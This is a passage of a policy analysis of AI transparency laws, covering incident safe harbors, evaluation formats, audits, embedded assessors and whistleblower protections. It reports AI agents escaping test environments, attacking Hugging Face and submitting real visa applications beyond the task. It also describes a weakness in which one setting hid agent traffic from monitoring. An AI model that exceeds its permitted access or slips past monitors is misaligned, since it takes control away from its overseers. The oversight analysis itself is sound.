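The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how strong it would have to be. A company disclosed an incident when the chance of exposure was above L/(L + S), where L is the loss if the incident becomes known and S is the extra loss for hiding it. If a safe harbor spares companies that report a share d of the loss, the threshold becomes

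(1 − d) × L / (L + S)

With L at 30 and S at 10, a safe harbor that removes 80% of the loss lowers the threshold from 75% to 15%. A company would still keep quiet about an escape with a 10% chance of becoming public. To change that, S would have to exceed 30, compared with 270 without the safe harbor. Leniency for companies that report therefore makes a penalty for hiding far more effective. The EPA's offer worked in a similar way, because companies that declined it risked much larger fines.

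The record of 2026 suggests that companies hold back some incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from a research institute, notes that OpenAI told European authorities about the attack on Hugging Face. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* records that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software components. OpenAI also has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. It recommends interpreting the reporting duty more broadly and strengthening incentives for voluntary reports.

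Companies sometimes report incidents without legal protection. While testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form, Anthropic discovered that the model had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Because the incident did so little harm, Anthropic had less to fear from reporting it than OpenAI had from the Hugging Face attack, so the case is weak evidence that companies would report serious incidents without protection. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an official to design a process for this.

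GovAI would require reports of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use, and would pilot safe harbors for candid early reports. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much leniency AI companies need. The definition will be harder. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident. That law does offer a model for the protection itself. Courts may not admit a company's report as evidence, but the company's ordinary records remain available to them. A clause for AI could combine the two:

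> No party may use a report filed within ten days of discovery as evidence against the developer that filed it, and a court shall reduce any penalty for the reported conduct by 80%. This section does not protect logs or other existing records, and it does not apply to knowing violations or to incidents that injured anyone outside the company.

A company might abuse this protection by reporting everything to immunize itself, but it gains less if the protection covers the report and not the facts behind it. Trivial reports could still overwhelm the state. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns against designing one channel for several purposes and treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as distinct tools. Developers could, for example, share technical lessons about failed test environments with each other through one channel and use the protected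 channel only for near misses that the state may need to investigate.

### Standard formats that allow ranking

Two developers can publish honest scores that can't be compared because one gave its model ten attempts per task and the other allowed only one. A standard format removes this obstacle. It also makes omissions easier to notice, since an empty cell in a table is easier to see than a missing paragraph in a long report.

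Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a system that collects public test results and shows which details are missing. It covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The researchers also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider both reported the same benchmark for the same model. The developers published none of these basic settings, while the outsiders published an average of 16.6%.

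Unreported test settings matter because scores vary so much. When several organizations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than five percentage points in 94 of 181 cases. Three organizations gave GPT-5 scores from 84.7% to 98.9% on one mathematics benchmark. A developer that may choose its own test setup can move up a ranking without improving its model.

Evaluation cards show which details are missing from published results, but they can't show tests that a developer ran and never mentioned. The cards have a field for a link to a preregistration, a public plan of the tests that someone intends to run. Such plans would let readers spot unreported tests, as the FDA's records did for antidepressants. The field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection. The cards could reveal unreported tests only if a law or a strong custom made developers register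 tests in advance.

Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades and publish no ranking of completeness because they worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as proof of good testing. Other rankings justify their caution. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse.

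Singh and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in AI. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions differ only by random error, the best will on average score about two standard errors above its true level. A clause on formats should therefore cover the number of attempts:

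> A developer shall publish each result in the state's machine-readable format, with the benchmark version, the settings, the margin of error, the number of attempts per task, and the number of model versions that it tested.

Illinois will already require machine-readable summaries, but a summary that a computer can read may still contain no score.

### What each design would bring out

SB 53 allows, or may allow, a developer to stay silent in each of these three cases. In the first, a developer's model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, below the limit of 50%. In the second, a developer never ran the hacking test. In the third, a developer loses control of its agents for an hour, and nobody is hurt. The table shows what each design would add, assuming that the sample clauses apply, the standard and the list include the hacking test, and everyone obeys.

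| Design | Score of 40% | Test never run | Harmless escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The score, or "withheld" with a reason | "Not run" with a reason | Nothing |
| Comply or explain | The score, if the standard requires it, or an explanation | An explanation | Nothing |
| Duty triggered by bad results | The score, because it is above half the limit | The extra duties apply anyway | Nothing |
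| Safe harbor | Nothing | Nothing | Probably a confidential report |
| Standard format | A comparable score, if the developer publishes one | Nothing, unless blank rows must stay in | Nothing |

No single design covers all three cases. If a legislature could add only one, the fixed list would probably improve public reports the most, because it covers both kinds of missing test result and makes the other rules easier to apply. But it would not have helped with the dozens of escapes that OpenAI reportedly kept private in 2026. A safe harbor for near misses would suit those better, though the public would learn about them only if the state published what it learned.

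### Longer forms, aging lists and dangerous details

Risk factors have buried readers of annual reports partly because extra general language protects companies. A table with fixed entries leaves less room for such language, and 40 rows fit on two pages, so lawyers and companies have less reason to object that more required entries will bury readers too. Reuel and colleagues also present the same record both as a plain-language summary for policymakers and as full settings for researchers. The work for developers need not be large either. *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, a rough draft on an online forum, would require developers to list the worst behaviors they tried to provoke and at least one setting in which the model did worse than a baseline. Its estimate of 4 to 10 hours for the first version is a guess, and covers filling in the card but not running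 the tests.

Fixed lists of tests age quickly. OpenAI has changed its hacking tests several times in under a year, and a developer that must keep running an obsolete test has less time for a useful one. The legislature can name just the risks in the statute, such as help with cyberattacks, and let an agency update the tests every six months. New York's new office could do this by regulation, but California would need a new statute. When the agency replaces a test, developers could run both the old and new versions once so that readers can still compare results over time. Developers will also train their models to do well on any test they know about. The agency could keep some questions secret, though it would need skilled staff to write new ones.

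The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure can help attackers. A developer can usually publish a score without explaining how to repeat it, and can give a range, such as "25% to 50%", when the exact figure would help an attacker. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level ladder of disclosure for hazardous or confidential findings, and a procedure for deciding disputes about the hazard. But a "withheld" entry can itself help attackers. If a developer publishes 39 results and withholds the one on biological weapons for public safety, it has told attackers which model to try. For the few most dangerous subjects, the state could require every developer to send the result only to officials, so that the public entry looks the same whatever the result. The public would then learn nothing from the entry and would have to rely on the officials.

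Published results mostly show rivals what a model can do, which they can often discover by using it once it is released. But if an unreleased model scored high on automating AI research, publishing the score could push competitors to hurry, even if it revealed no method. Delaying publication by three or six months would reduce that effect and still give the public a record. A delay would not suit results that call for immediate safeguards, which the developer should report to the state at once.

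## Outside checks on what companies report

A list of required tests works only if developers fill it in honestly. A developer that has run a test can still write "not run", and readers won't catch it unless they have a second source of information, such as an auditor or an employee who talks. A second source also gives developers that never lie less reason to hide a bad result, since it may come out anyway.

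### How the chance of exposure changes the choice

The developers discussed earlier lose 20 points by publishing a score. Readers value a silent developer at 20, so one that scored 30 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 10.

Now suppose an outsider has a 40% chance of finding the score and publishing it, which costs the developer the same 20 points. Silence is then worth

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16

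so hiding the score gains the developer 6 points instead of 10. It still stays silent. But if readers take another 20 points off a developer that they catch hiding a result, silence is worth

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (10 − 20) = 8

and the developer publishes. As with incident reports, exposure works best when hiding carries an extra penalty. With this one, a chance of exposure above one in three is enough to make the developer publish its 30. Other developers make similar calculations, and those that remain silent look worse as a result. Once readers have adjusted, only developers scoring below about 13 stay silent, compared with 40 before.

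### The audit that California dropped

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding an annual audit to SB 53. From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor to report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol (the draft's name for a framework) and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear for the auditor to tell. The auditor would have had access to any material reasonably necessary for the audit. It would have sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days, and could have faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for breaking the rules, for example by knowingly leaving out a material fact.

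The requirement to report unclear passages might have had more effect than the compliance check. An auditor would have had to list a promise of "appropriate" safeguards as one it couldn't verify, so companies could no longer have relied on vague wording as a safe way to avoid a breach. But the Attorney General's annual report would have included only anonymised, combined information, so the public would have learned little from the audits.

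The committee compared developers without auditors to students grading their own exams. It chose 2030 as the start date for required audits because commenters on the state's expert report had warned that AI auditing was immature and lacked standards. The audit requirement was removed before the bill became law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that without outside verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in "fairly egregious cases".

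Another provision in the draft would have made outside tests easier to judge by requiring transparency reports to state how long outside testers had the model before release, whether they were independent, and how the developer restricted what they could disclose. The final law requires reports to state only the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Some developers volunteer more. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that two outside groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also points out that the European Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

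From 2028, Illinois will require a large developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with the state's rules on frameworks and reports. That is two years before the date California had planned for audits and then abandoned. The Illinois audit covers compliance, not safety, so a developer could pass by following a framework that commits it to very little. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

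### When the company chooses and pays

An auditor that a company can replace has a reason to please it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan measured how much this matters in Gujarat, an Indian state where many polluting factories must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes their two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers made several changes at once:

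- they assigned each factory an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
- a second team returned to some factories and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

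Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives and not from finding more honest auditors. Because the researchers made all the changes at once, the experiment can't show which one mattered most.

Illinois has adopted the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. It could instead assign the auditors itself and pay them from a charge on developers, much as New York will fund its new office. The rest of the Gujarat model is harder to copy. There are only a few frontier developers and not many qualified auditors, so random assignment would often match the same auditor with the same developer again. A second team can also repeat a smoke measurement more easily than a judgment about whether a company "substantially complied" with its framework, though it could at least rerun a sample of the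 tests.

Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but the company has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose from a harsh report than its evaluation fee.

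### Assessors inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model through the same kind of interface that customers use, but an *embedded assessor* works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. One weakness was that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitoring skipped it, which nobody could have discovered by reading a system card.

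In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company agreed to more visits and they spent six days there. They still couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

Longer arrangements followed. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The six assessors received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. The table compares what the two companies can do to a report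 before the public sees it.

| Arrangement | What the company may remove | Whether it can block or delay the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the scope and terms | It could have removed almost all the findings |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Narrow categories of sensitive information | No veto |
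| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information | It can request a delay |
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Narrowly defined sensitive information | No power to block |

Of the existing arrangements, METR's includes the strongest right to publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights. Anthropic's right to redact still matters a great deal, since the company made heavy cuts to METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

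METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was withheld, which they can't learn from most system cards. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might interpret it differently but can't examine it because of the redactions.

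An embedded assessor can also discourage a company from disclosing less in its public reports than in its internal ones. Because METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, the public learned that they differed. A company that expects an assessor to compare the two versions has a reason to keep them similar.

Charnock and colleagues discuss an *exit clause* that would let a company block an assessor's findings but not hide that the review took place. This should in theory discourage companies from blocking findings, because readers would know for certain that the findings existed. But some readers might take the review itself as reassurance, a danger that Charnock and colleagues recognise. The people who overrated silent senders in the number game would probably make this mistake too. An exit clause would work better if the assessor could also say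 that the company had blocked publication.

### Whether the assessors are independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small compared with the company it assesses.

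This criticism is a stronger argument against relying on METR alone than against giving it access. METR found real weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and has publicly disagreed with the company. Charnock and colleagues also consider it impractical to exclude everyone with past connections to a developer, because so few people have the expertise. They suggest rotating the assessors, requiring a waiting period before an assessor joins a developer, and making assessors disclose conflicts of interest.

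Making evaluators independent wouldn't make their methods reliable. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### Access that a company can take back

Anthropic compares its METR assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, METR has no legal right of access and is there at Anthropic's invitation. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Charnock and colleagues warn that when reviews happen case by case, a company may invite assessors when it expects good findings and find reasons to wait when it doesn't.

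So far, Anthropic has not responded to criticism by withdrawing access. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated AI research. METR later updated the review to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make, and published both versions with an explanation of the differences. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is encouraging, but a finding that would delay a profitable release would be a harder test than criticism of an argument in a report.

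If Anthropic expelled METR now, it would make news, and readers would probably assume the worst. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company that wanted less scrutiny would have quieter options, such as answering requests slowly, narrowing the scope or letting an agreement expire. Written access rights make it harder to stall or narrow the scope, but only a legal duty would deal with expiring agreements.

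A company may have an innocent reason for offering no access. Assessors are scarce, and a small developer may struggle to find any. A company may also fear that assessors who work with several developers will reveal its secrets to a rival, but this reason is less convincing when rivals with similar secrets have accepted the risk. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a trial and let it publish without their approval.

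xAI was not among the four, although its chief executive, Elon Musk, has since expressed general support for embedded assessors. Its absence would be stronger evidence of reluctance if METR had invited it and it had declined. Evaluators could make such gaps easier to interpret by publishing the names of the companies that turn them down.

### Whistleblowers

Companies can choose their auditors and assessors, but not which employees will report problems. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

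The whistleblower protection became much narrower during 2025. The July draft covered contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk, as well as ordinary employees. The final law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The draft protected reports that a company's activities posed a catastrophic risk, while the final law requires a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

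An engineer who maintains servers might notice that AI agents have been leaving their test environment. Managing safety risks isn't part of the engineer's job, so SB 53's special whistleblower protection probably doesn't apply. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting that the company had broken the law, including by violating its own framework. It would offer little protection for reporting something dangerous but legal, which is the gap the special protection was supposed to fill.

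The number of people who can speak safely affects the chance of exposure. Suppose 50 people know about a bad result and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), as in the earlier example. If the law protects only ten of them and the others stay quiet, the chance falls to about 10%. The developer that scored 30 would then hide its score again, despite the 20-point penalty.

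The chance that the public finds out is even lower than 40%. SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, not to journalists, so the public may hear nothing unless the Attorney General acts. The European Union's whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, are broader. They cover contractors and suppliers' staff, and in some circumstances they protect people who go public.

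The July draft would also have stopped developers from using contracts to silence firms that help them manage catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees. This provision would have covered many outside evaluators. Without it, an assessor who finds something alarming has to rely mainly on the agreement with the developer for protection. Charnock and colleagues' suggestion that these agreements preserve whistleblowing rights is therefore more important in California than it might seem.

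### What companies tell only the regulator

Officials receive SB 53's summaries of the risks from internal use and the model reports under the European Code of Practice, but don't publish them. The July draft of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, which the committee considered particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before a model's release. The draft would also have required developers to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds, but the final law includes neither requirement.

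Confidentiality should make companies more candid. A developer that tells only a regulator about a weakness doesn't alarm customers, help attackers or inform rivals. The remaining deterrent is that the regulator might use the information against the developer or pass it to someone who will.

But a candid filing is useful only if its reader can act on it. ARI points out that SB 53 doesn't require a developer to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk it has found in a model already in use. If California's Office of Emergency Services learned that an internal model was dangerous, it would have no power under SB 53 to make the company fix the model. The European AI Office is in a stronger position because the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines.

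Powerful regulators can still fail to act on what they know. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to Michael Barr's review for the Federal Reserve. Supervisors had not made the bank fix the problems in time, and depositors and investors could not see the warnings. Secrecy is easier to justify in banking than in AI, because publishing a warning can start a run that destroys the bank, while an AI model doesn't become more dangerous if customers leave its developer after a bad test result.

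Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives another reason for publishing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If only a few reviewers see the evidence and the public sees only their verdict, other researchers can't find the reviewers' mistakes or develop better standards. This objection applies to both METR's redacted assessment and a confidential filing. It is weaker for established tests, where an official can compare a score with a known threshold.

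Confidential filings are best suited to dangerous details, such as how to defeat a developer's monitoring. California could at least publish the date of each internal-use filing and the number of models it covers. That would reveal little to rivals but let outsiders know that unreleased models like Anthropic's Model 2 exist.

Regulators can also use confidential filings to check what companies publish. The AI Office receives detailed results for models whose developers also publish system cards, so it can look for reassuring claims in the cards that the full results don't support. California's office has less to compare because it receives only summaries, and only about internal use.
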